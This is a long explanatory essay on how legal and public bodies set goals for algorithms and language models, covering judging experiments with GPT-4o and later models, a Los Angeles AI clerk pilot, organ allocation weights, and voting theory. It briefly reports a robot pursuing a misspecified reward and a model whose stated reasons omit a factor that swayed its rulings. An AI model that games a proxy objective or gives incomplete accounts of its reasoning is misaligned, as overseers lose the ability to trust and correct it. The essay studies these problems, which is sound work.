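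Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything and because drafting more terms takes time and money. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. People also leave gaps on purpose, when they expect to renegotiate later or think a court will know more by the time a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in AI objectives are likewise routine and largely unavoidable.

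A sentencing statute is like a contract with deliberate gaps. Parliament listed five purposes for sentencing adults and left judges, who would know the facts of each case, to balance them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety research to explain how people cope with gaps. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its objective doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk round the vase, because she knows that her employer might charge her for breaking it, that other people would think badly of her, and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the agreement.

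A general rule against disturbing things would not solve the robot's problem. The boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out how a community would judge an action, and that count a likely judgement of wrongdoing against the action. Designers would not write one community's values into the machine.

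For a language model to fill gaps in a sentencing statute as well as a good judge does, several things would have to be true:

- It notices when its instructions leave out something important.
- It predicts correctly how the courts and the wider community would deal with the omission.
- It lets that prediction override the literal instruction when the two conflict.
- It recognises when the community has no settled answer, and leaves the question to someone with authority to decide it.

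Current models can often do the first two in everyday situations because they have learnt from a vast amount of writing about what people expect of each other. Sentencing is harder because the law appoints the judge to fill the gap. If a model predicts what a court would do and the court then adopts the prediction, nobody has decided the question afresh. A program that imitates past sentences has the same defect.

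The comparison with contracts also suggests a reason not to reward a model too strongly for what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test results, because teachers paid by results would neglect whatever the tests leave out. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a sentencing assistant only for citing guidelines accurately might get perfect citations but a careless account of the offender's circumstances.

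### Turning broad aims into specific commands

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance exactly what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves a court to decide afterwards what the duty required. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict that technology will make the choice between them unnecessary. Legislatures would state their goals, and machines would translate them into a "vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Casey and Niblett call these commands micro-directives. For example, a machine might work out a speed limit of 43 for a driver from the rain, the traffic and her own record, and display it on her dashboard.

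This is appealing because people would know exactly what the law required of them, and the requirement would still fit their situation. The legal scholars Endicott and Yeung describe the supposed promise of such technology as an escape from law's "clumsy dependence on general rules".

At sentencing, the judge would receive the command, which might be "nine months, suspended, with drug treatment". To produce it, the machine would need instructions on how far preventing crime justifies departing from what the burglar deserves. Parliament never set that balance, and leaving it open may have made it easier for members who disagreed about punishment to vote for the same list of purposes. With micro-directives, lawmakers would have to settle the trade-off before the first case or leave it to whoever built the machine.

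A defender of the proposal could reply that judges already settle these trade-offs, one case at a time and often without stating them, whereas voters could see a choice made by the legislature. This is an advantage if legislators can agree, but if they cannot, they may pass a vague aim and leave a contractor to set the weight. Lawmakers would also have less information than judges, who learn things about unusual cases that nobody drafting a statute could have known.

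In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale objects to translating law into computer code because code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language often has. Attempts to replace every standard with a rule have failed, and he expects most attempts to rewrite law as software to fail too.

This objection still applies to a language model, even though it can take a statute's vague words as they stand. If it recommended sentences for 10,000 burglars, those recommendations would reflect some average balance between desert and crime prevention, and no legislator would have chosen that balance either.

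### GPT-4o decides a war crimes appeal

Researchers have begun to look for models' implicit goals by giving them cases that human judges have already decided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which US federal judges had responded more to a defendant's personal characteristics than to precedent.

In the case, a general appeals against his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question is whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. The researchers varied two things:

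- Precedent. Some participants received an earlier decision that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that required it, which favoured reversal.
- Sympathy. The general either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. This had little or no bearing on the legal question.

Spamann and Klöhn had tested 31 judges and later 91 law students. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times, working from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full documents were too long for it. The percentages below are calculated from the differences between groups reported in the journal version, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026).

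| Precedent favours | General is | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students who did | GPT-4o runs that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Changing the precedent moved GPT-4o's rate of upholding the conviction by 22 percentage points on average. Changing the general's character moved it by only 6 points, which could easily be chance. In the standing instruction, Posner and Saran told the model only that it was an appeals judge and must affirm or reverse the lower court's decision, so its tendency to follow precedent probably came from training. They suspect that it learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, from the many texts that repeat it.

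However, GPT-4o did not simply follow precedent. When precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs, more often than the students did. Appeal courts uphold most decisions, and the model may also have learnt this pattern.

Posner and Saran give a weak argument that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals. They reason that it decided like students, and few people think students make better judges. But on a narrow legal question, the students may have been right. The judges had only an hour, and three of them wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. The judges were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic general's conviction when precedent was against it, which no theory of judging recommends. Chance may explain some of this, because there were so few judges in each group.

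Posner and Saran make a better point when they say that judges who depart from the rules sometimes prevent results the public would find intolerable. One artificial case cannot show how valuable that is. The general's character also matters less on appeal than it would at sentencing, where remorse is often a lawful reason for a shorter term. A model that ignores remorse when it is legally irrelevant might still count it when a guideline lists it, but the experiment did not test this.

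### Whether different instructions change the decision

If a court can set a model's goal in words, changing the words should change its decisions in the intended way. Posner and Saran tried several instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges.

The researchers told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too. GPT-4o still did not favour the sympathetic general. It often acknowledged his later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. The instruction did not mention precedent, yet precedent stopped having a clear effect on the model's decisions.

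The researchers also told the model to decide as a legal realist, who thinks that policy and morality can justify departing from a rule. They used the version of the case in which it had upheld the sympathetic general's conviction every time. It continued to do so, using policy arguments to defend the precedent instead of questioning it. But it could describe how other people might decide: given a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller with five fictional judges, it predicted that two of them would reverse the conviction.

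An apparently minor change, asking GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, had a larger effect. Posner and Saran found that precedent then influenced the model's decisions more than before, and that sympathy for the defendant influenced them too. They present this as bringing the model closer to the human judges. But by their account, the model was more likely to uphold the sympathetic general's conviction, while the judges had been harsher on the unsympathetic general. The model never mentioned sympathy in its reasons, so a court that read only those reasons would have missed its influence.

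AI models sometimes give different answers to identically worded questions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models chose the winner of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even though the researchers had set their randomness to zero.

None of these tests involved choosing a prison term. A sentence can change slightly, so a new instruction might add two months to a burglar's term without changing any verdict. A court would need to test for that separately before using a model to recommend sentences.

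### Newer models and an ordinary lawsuit

The journal version of *Judge AI* repeats the war crimes experiment with six newer models and with GPT-4o at other randomness settings. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by about 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60.

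GPT-4.1 was the exception, and was closer to the judges. It tended to go against precedent at one randomness setting and to follow it at a slightly higher one. A court could easily overlook this setting because it is not part of the instructions.

*Silicon Formalism* uses a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured as a passenger in her friend's car and sues him. The judge only has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to part of her damages. Under Nebraska law she receives $750,000 for pain and similar harms, while the version of Kansas law in the experiment limits her to $250,000.

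The correct answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which of the two people seemed more sympathetic.

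GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, decided the eight versions of the case 25 times each and gave the expected answer every time. Posner and Saran also tested other models:

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
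| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, so its 50% result does not mean that it guessed. It may have favoured the law of the state where both people lived, whatever its instructions required. GPT-5 was much steadier, and its decisions stayed the same even when Posner and Saran told it that it was part of an experiment and should consider sympathy directly.

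The judges applied the Kansas limit less often than the law required, in 31% of their cases instead of 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust for a disfigured woman to lose two-thirds of her damages. The two Llama models also tended not to apply the limit.

The gap between the judges and GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always points to the state where both people lived, because courts applying it must also consider several other connections. If they are right, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate readings of a vague law, and GPT-5's perfect score partly measures its agreement with the researchers.

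This matters for sentencing, where the statutes are even vaguer. When judges interpret a standard differently, lawyers can argue over the interpretations and an appeal court can choose between them. A model that interprets the standard the same way every time in practice turns it into a rule. That would make sentences more consistent, but it would also settle questions that Parliament and Congress left open.

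### The trial in California

Some courts already use language models to prepare decisions. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County began testing an AI assistant, Learned Hand, in February 2026, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The assistant combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly in civil cases, for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative (provisional) rulings. Riverside County is running a smaller trial with seven attorneys and does not use the tool for tentative rulings.

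The Los Angeles court says it tests the assistant on motions that judges have already decided, but its contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases. The contract also covers requests to exclude evidence from criminal trials and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases.

It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe racial bias affected. Two senior judges raised this possibility at a lunch for colleagues, but the court and the company deny having any plans for it. One judge at the lunch feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, has a similar worry about tentative rulings in general, because he thinks a draft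 could sway a judge who has not yet analysed the law independently.

Several groups shape this assistant's goals. The three AI companies trained the underlying models. Learned Hand built the product and presumably wrote most of its standing instructions, though the news reports do not identify their author. Judges also contribute, since the tool can use samples of their writing style, according to *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, said the company would have to develop any tool for Racial Justice Act petitions with the court.

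An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that judges who let models interpret legal language risk handing part of their job to companies with reasons to influence the results. Even if developers choose a court's values well, they might have no right to choose them.

A court spokesperson said the assistant has to meet the standards expected of law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether it is safe for criminal cases. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when LAist ran the story. People before the court may also find it hard to ask about the tool's instructions, because the policies in both counties require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so nobody has to tell a defendant that a model drafted a ruling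 if a judge then edited it.

Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing the most advanced models. Court staff could use it to run experiments like Posner and Saran's. They could take a motion to exclude evidence, change only the defendant's race or the wording of the standing instruction, and count how often the draft ruling changed.

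## Ways of asking the public what a system should value

Experiments like those Martin proposes can reveal how much weight a court's software gives to a fact, but not how much it ought to give. To find that out, an agency or a designer can ask people who will live with the results. Several have tried:

| Who asked | Whom they asked | The question | Use of the answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
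| The US transplant network, about kidneys | Patients, donors, doctors and others | Is this draft formula fair? | A committee revised the formula | New formula in 2014 |
| The same network, about lungs | 196 people, mostly transplant professionals and patients | Which of two criteria matters more, and by how much? | A committee consulted the answers when it set weights | New score in 2023, with different weights since 2026 |
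| Boston's school district | Families and school staff | Which start times do you prefer? | An optimiser searched for a timetable | Withdrawn in 2017 after protests |
| Researchers at DeepMind | Players of an online game | Which of two rules would you rather play under? | They trained a system to win votes | Its rule beat three rivals |

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. Whenever a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, the candidates are ranked by a national formula written by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Congress told the network to use medical criteria, but these cannot determine who should get a kidney when many patients could benefit from it. *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation), by David Robinson, who studies how public bodies govern software, describes how the network remade the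 formula between 2004 and 2014.

Americans had tried a more direct method in the early 1960s. Belding Scribner, a Seattle doctor, had four dialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a panel that included a minister, a housewife and a banker chose among those patients. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says the panel had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men who supported families. It closed after a public outcry. The kidney reformers asked people about a general rule instead of individual patients.

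The network's first idea was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Suppose a kidney would add 15 years to a 25-year-old's life and five to a 60-year-old's. The younger patient would get it, even if the older one had waited much longer. Many doctors liked this objective because it values a year of anyone's life equally.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, objected to the new formula at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and the formula would penalise him for having looked after himself and put off needing a transplant until middle age. In a talk hosted by Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson says that the network abandoned the proposal after this meeting. He also credits a simulation, which showed that transplants would triple for people in their twenties and fall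 by about half for people over 50.

A formula that maximised years of life would also disadvantage patients who have had poor access to medical care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to care. People who have gone without care often have other illnesses too, so a transplant adds fewer years to their lives and the formula would put them further back in the queue.

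The next proposal would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, and offered the rest first to people within 15 years of the donor's age. It was meant to keep everyone's chance of a transplant the same and change only which kidney they got. Critics called the age matching discriminatory, and the network dropped it too. The formula that took effect in December 2014 still gives the best kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, but allocates the others mainly by waiting time.

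Years of life therefore still counted for something. Northwestern University's *Friedewald Helps Develop Proposed Changes to Kidney Transplantation Process* (2012) put the expected gain from the later plan at more than 8,000 years of life annually. (The university employed the chairman of the committee that wrote it.)

The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of the day a patient joined the list, which helped people who had joined late because they had poor access to care. Robinson reports that the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly. The new priorities may also have done harm. *Burden of excess mortality*, a study of deaths after the change, suggests that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

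Robinson does not think the participants reached consensus. He says ten years of debate partly changed their minds and partly wore them down, until they would accept a compromise they had helped to make. Acceptance that comes from fatigue is a poor reason to think a formula fair, but the participants did get the network to give up two proposals. Critics of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, by contrast, could not get its commission to drop the forecast they objected to. Weimer and Wilk, who traced how concerns about equity changed the kidney proposal, also see potential in this way of making rules.

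The consultation barely addressed one large inequality. The formula offered kidneys first to patients in the donor's geographic zone, and median waits were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Robinson found hardly any discussion of the zones in thousands of pages of records from a decade of meetings. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York City who needed a lung, sued over the zones for lungs. A lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away because that person lived in the donor's zone. Within a week the network had replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

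### How comparisons of lung patients became weights

The network later decided to replace the remaining boundaries in lung allocation with a single score for each candidate. Lungs were the first organ to change, according to OPTN (2021). Under the old system, a patient just inside a circle could come before a much sicker one just outside it. The new score adds up points for several criteria, including distance, so somebody has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

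The network gathered opinions using the analytic hierarchy process, a form of pairwise comparison. Participants compare two criteria at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose one participant considers three criteria. She thinks that urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and six times as important as a short journey for the lungs. She also thinks that survival is four times as important as a short journey. A standard way to turn her answers into weights has four steps:

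1. Put the answers in a grid, with the reverse comparisons as fractions.
2. Multiply the numbers in each row.
3. Take the cube root of each product, because there are three criteria.
4. Divide each cube root by the total of all three.

| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 32% |
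| Short journey | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/24 | 0.35 | 9% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival and six times as important as a short journey, survival should be three times as important as a short journey, but she said four. The weights are a compromise, in which survival counts about 3.6 times as much as a short journey.

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people did the exercise with six criteria. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital staff and 31% were patients. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on it. Alcorn warns that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and it would be wrong to say that the American public chose the weights.

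The result depended on how the network combined the answers. A simple average favoured the views of hospital staff, because more of them took part. Alcorn also calculated an average that counted six groups equally, which gave each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. The groups disagreed most clearly about the balance between urgency and survival. The old lung score had given urgency 67% of the weight and survival 33%. Hospital staff preferred 56% for urgency and 44% for survival, while participants from the general public preferred 36% and 64%.

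A more basic problem is that "How important is distance?" has no clear answer unless the question specifies how much distance. Analysts also estimated the weights implied by the old allocation rules, and distance came out at 81%. They had compared a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far to transport a lung. The weight was far smaller with less extreme distances. Stevenson and Mayson's survey on jail and crime partly avoided this problem because it used specific amounts, such as a month in jail against one burglary.

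The wording of the question mattered too. Participants compared urgency with the chance of surviving at least a year after a transplant. Some wrote that a year was too short, and one said they would have voted differently on longer-term outcomes. The score that the network adopted uses five-year survival, so it weights an outcome that participants had not been asked to compare.

The lung committee did the exercise as well. Its members put urgency first, at 27%, while the equal-group average put it third, at 18%. According to the committee's minutes in OPTN (2020), the results could help to inform the weights. They did not determine them. The committee used them to choose scenarios for computer modelling, and the adopted weights differ from the participants' average in several places:

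| Criterion | Participants' average, 2020 | Adopted in 2023 | In force since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder to find | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having once donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

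(The average counts the six groups equally. The published figures add up to 98%.)

Early results were mostly good. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. They also report longer journeys and more lungs allocated out of sequence, meaning someone received a lung ahead of people with higher scores. Hartwig chaired the lung committee when the network reconsidered the weights.

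### The 2025 change to the lung weights

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, wanted fewer lungs to go out of sequence. On 20 November 2025 the network's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce all the other weights in proportion. The board used an emergency procedure, so the public could comment only afterwards.

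Raising the weight on efficiency by five points, from 10 to 15 out of 100, can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose Ana is far from the donor and scores 60 of the 90 points for everything except efficiency, and 2 of the 10 for efficiency. Ben is nearby and scores 55 and 6. Ana leads by 62 to 61 under the old weights. Ben leads by 60.9 to 59.7 under the new ones, if we ignore a change in how the network converts distance into points.

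The lung committee was uncomfortable with the change because allocation out of sequence had already fallen almost to its earlier level. OPTN (2025) records that nine members backed the 15% weight as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting, and three abstained. The modelling was limited because the committee had little time, but it showed that deaths on the waiting list rose if efficiency counted for more than 15%. Even at 15%, short people remained at particular risk of being disadvantaged, because they need smaller lungs and have fewer suitable donors.

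The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposes the change (ISHLT, 2026). The society points out that the committee had also voted unanimously to leave the weight alone while it monitored the trend, and that the network did not finish the modelling the committee had requested. The network took about six months to put its emergency measure into effect, and Neeraj Sinha argued in a public comment to HRSA that this delay is evidence that there was no emergency.

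The new weights took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group that campaigned against them. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that they are in force, although the agency's page about the proposal still labels the old weights "current". The comment period closed on 3 July. The new weights will expire after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces them. The board's agenda for 20 August, in OPTN (2026), did not include a vote on them.

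The argument for the change is that a score does little good if hospitals do not follow it. Participants in 2020 could not take this into account because nobody had used the score yet. But the board could have asked again in 2025. Instead, it put five points on the criterion that the participants had ranked last.

### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan new start times. Start times affect how many buses the district needs, because one bus can serve several schools that start at different hours. The district also wanted teenagers to start later, since they lose sleep when school starts early, and young children to finish before late afternoon. It surveyed families and staff on their preferred times, and the researchers wrote an optimiser to search for a timetable that did well on all these aims.

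The district announced the result in December 2017. Most teenagers would start later, but many younger children would have to start at 7:15 or 7:30. Parents protested that they could not rearrange their jobs and childcare, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

The survey had asked people which times they liked, but not how much changing would disrupt their lives. Suppose the families at one school would each lose one point of satisfaction by moving from 8:30 to 7:30, and the families at another school of the same size would each gain two points by moving from 7:30 to 8:30. An optimiser that counts only these preferences will swap the two schools' times, for a net gain of one point per pair of families. If rearranging work and childcare takes three points from every family, the swap instead produces a net loss of five points per pair.

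A drawback of counting the burden of changing school start times is that it protects the families who have the best times now. A district might reasonably decide that some families should bear that burden so that others can have a fairer timetable. But asking parents about their own child's start time does not show whether they would accept a worse one to help other people's teenagers.

Boston's families also saw the consequences much later in the process than the kidney patients did. The transplant network published simulations of who would gain and lose while its formula was still a draft, but most Boston parents learnt what their preferences had led to when the district announced the timetable it had already chosen.

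### Voting on the results

A designer can let people experience the results of different rules and then vote on the rules, instead of asking them about criteria. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) tested this with an online investment game. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three usually received fewer. Everyone chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

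The researchers compared three rules that people had designed:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives players shares in proportion to the coins they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule gives players shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

For example, if the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of their 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The rules divide it as follows:

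| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5 |

To find a more popular rule, the researchers first trained programs to imitate how people had played and voted. They then trained another system to design a rule that would win the imitation players' votes, and tested that rule on new groups of people. Each group played under two rules and voted for one. The system's rule won a majority against each of the three rivals. It rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they put in, much like the liberal egalitarian rule, but gave almost nothing back to anyone who put in less than about half.

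The system was trained to win votes, so the researchers did not have to decide how much equality was worth, but their choices still affected the result. Three of the four players in each group were usually poor, so a rule could win without the rich player's support. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training might have produced a less generous rule. Even if a majority approves of a rule, that may not give anyone the authority to impose it.

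*The AI Economist* (Zheng and colleagues, 2022) used similar technology without any vote. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, while another program learned to set their income taxes. In the best-known version, the designers trained it to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. An economy with productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5 then scores 50, while one with productivity of 80 and equality of 0.7 scores 56. Someone who cared mainly about total output would choose the first. The program could find taxes that scored well on this objective, but it had no data on whether anyone preferred the result.

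Later work has mixed the two approaches. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Koster and colleagues studied a game in which players receive resources from a shared pool and choose how much to give back. This time they trained the system to maximise the players' total return. It learned to give generously when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had not given back. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. It performed about as well as the system's rule, and players preferred it. An objective based only on payoffs leaves out that people may also care about understanding the rule.

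*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) replaced the workers with language models playing characters based on American census data. The characters could vote, and voting improved their total welfare in the simulation. But the votes were a model's guesses about how people would vote, so a government that relied on them would not have consulted the public.

### When majorities go round in circles

Votes can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three purposes of sentencing:

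| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Deterrence | Rehabilitation | Desert |
| Group 2 | Rehabilitation | Desert | Deterrence |
| Group 3 | Desert | Deterrence | Rehabilitation |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer deterrence to rehabilitation, so deterrence wins that vote by two to one. Rehabilitation beats desert by the same margin, because groups 1 and 2 prefer it. But groups 2 and 3 prefer desert to deterrence. Although each group's ranking is consistent, the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever purpose a designer chooses, two-thirds of the people would prefer another.

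Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, because the aim left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if people vote first between deterrence and rehabilitation, desert beats the winner.

Cycles arise especially easily when people vote on how to divide money. Suppose three players split nine coins. A split of 5, 4 and 0 loses to one of 0, 5 and 4, because the second and third players both gain. That split loses to 4, 0 and 5, which loses to the original split. The rule in the Democratic AI experiment beat three rivals, but another rule might have beaten it and still lost to one of those three.

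Even without a cycle, the method of voting can decide the result. Take 100 people with these rankings:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Deterrence | Rehabilitation | Desert |
| 35 | Desert | Rehabilitation | Deterrence |
| 25 | Rehabilitation | Desert | Deterrence |

If only first choices count, deterrence wins with 40 votes. If the top two go to a run-off, desert beats deterrence by 60 to 40. If people compare every pair, rehabilitation wins, beating deterrence by 60 to 40 and desert by 65 to 35. An official who wanted any one of these results could get it by choosing a method that sounds fair.

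In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better method of counting can remove the problem entirely. His theorem concerns any method that combines people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking without cycles. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
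- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Counting first choices breaks the third condition. In the example with 100 people, deterrence beats desert by 40 votes to 35. If rehabilitation is removed, its 25 supporters switch to desert, which then wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed how they rank the two.

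Despite the theorem, the public may have values worth asking about, and a vote need not be arbitrary. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Cycles also disappear if people disagree along a single line. Suppose three people think that a burglar should get 6, 9 and 15 months, and each prefers a term closer to their own figure. Nine months then beats any other term in a majority vote. This works for the length of a sentence, but usually not for the weights given to several purposes of sentencing, because people can disagree about those in more than one direction.

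Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings. Participants in the lung exercise said how much more important one criterion was than another, and averages of such answers cannot form a cycle. If each of the three groups in the sentencing cycle gives 50% of the weight to its first choice, 30% to its second and 20% to its third, the average is a third for each purpose, and an algorithm could use those weights.

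Averaging people's answers lets them gain influence by exaggerating. If group 1 claims to want 80% for deterrence, 15% for rehabilitation and 5% for desert, the average weight on deterrence rises from 33% to 43%. Using the median answer for each purpose, and scaling the medians to add up to 100%, limits the rise to about four points.

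## Who has the right to set the goal

A method for combining people's answers can produce a set of weights, but it does not give anyone legitimacy, the right to impose those weights on a defendant who disagrees with them. When a legitimate body sets a threshold for detention, people who think the threshold is wrong may keep campaigning against it, but they have some reason besides fear of the police to accept it in the meantime.

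People often confuse legitimacy with three other things:

- Correctness. A statistician working alone might choose exactly the right threshold. Defendants could still ask what entitled her to choose it.
- Popularity. Most of a town may want a hated man in jail. A judge who releases him because the evidence is weak still acts legitimately.
- Legality. If only men can vote for a parliament, its sentencing acts may be valid law, but women have good grounds to deny that it has the right to make them.

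Scholars also distinguish normative legitimacy, which a body has if it has the right to decide, from empirical legitimacy, which it has if people believe that it does. A body can have one without the other. For example, a publicity campaign might persuade people to trust a sentencing tool without giving its owners any right to decide sentences. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* uses legitimacy to compare human judges with machines.

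### Participation, procedure and results

A goal can gain legitimacy from who took part in choosing it, how they chose it, and how good the results are. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Neither wide participation nor a careful procedure is enough by itself. An elected legislature could pick a threshold at random, and a panel that held hearings and published its reasons could consist entirely of prosecutors.

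Good results alone cannot show who had the right to set the goal, because people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether the results are good. A tool that halved the jail population without increasing crime would deserve support, but somebody has to decide that the jail population and crime are the results that matter.

In *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing*, Tiarks (2021) argues that fair procedure is a better basis for legitimacy than agreement with public opinion. In an English survey that she cites, 70% of people thought sentences were too lenient. This does not necessarily justify longer sentences, because people disagree with one another and become less punitive as they learn more about a particular crime. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people care more about whether a procedure was fair than about whether they agree with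 the outcome.

Tyler's research shows what people accept, so it is evidence about empirical legitimacy. But a court might satisfy many defendants with a polite hearing that never affected the outcome. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies stricter tests from political theory. Under these tests, officials must give reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. An independent body must be able to find out what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences. The people affected must also have a practical way to challenge the decision.

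Rost rates algorithmic sentencing in the United States as "strained" on all three requirements, meaning that it partly meets them but has faults that only reform can fix. He rates it "adequate" on how easily public bodies can correct the tools, since several places have restricted or withdrawn them. These are one analyst's judgements, and he accepts that others might reasonably rate the borderline cases differently.

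### Legislatures and judges

Legislators answer to voters, debate in public and make rules for a whole state. If a parliament decided that courts should detain no more than five people to prevent one offence, citizens who wanted a different figure would know which legislators to vote against.

In *The Institutional Design of Punishment*, Rappaport doubts that legislatures choose well. News coverage concentrates on the most disturbing crimes, voters react with anger, and legislators often respond quickly and with little discussion. Congress passed its penalties for crack cocaine after the death of the basketball player Len Bias, which news reports wrongly blamed on crack. This criticizes the quality of the decisions, but a bad law can still be legitimate.

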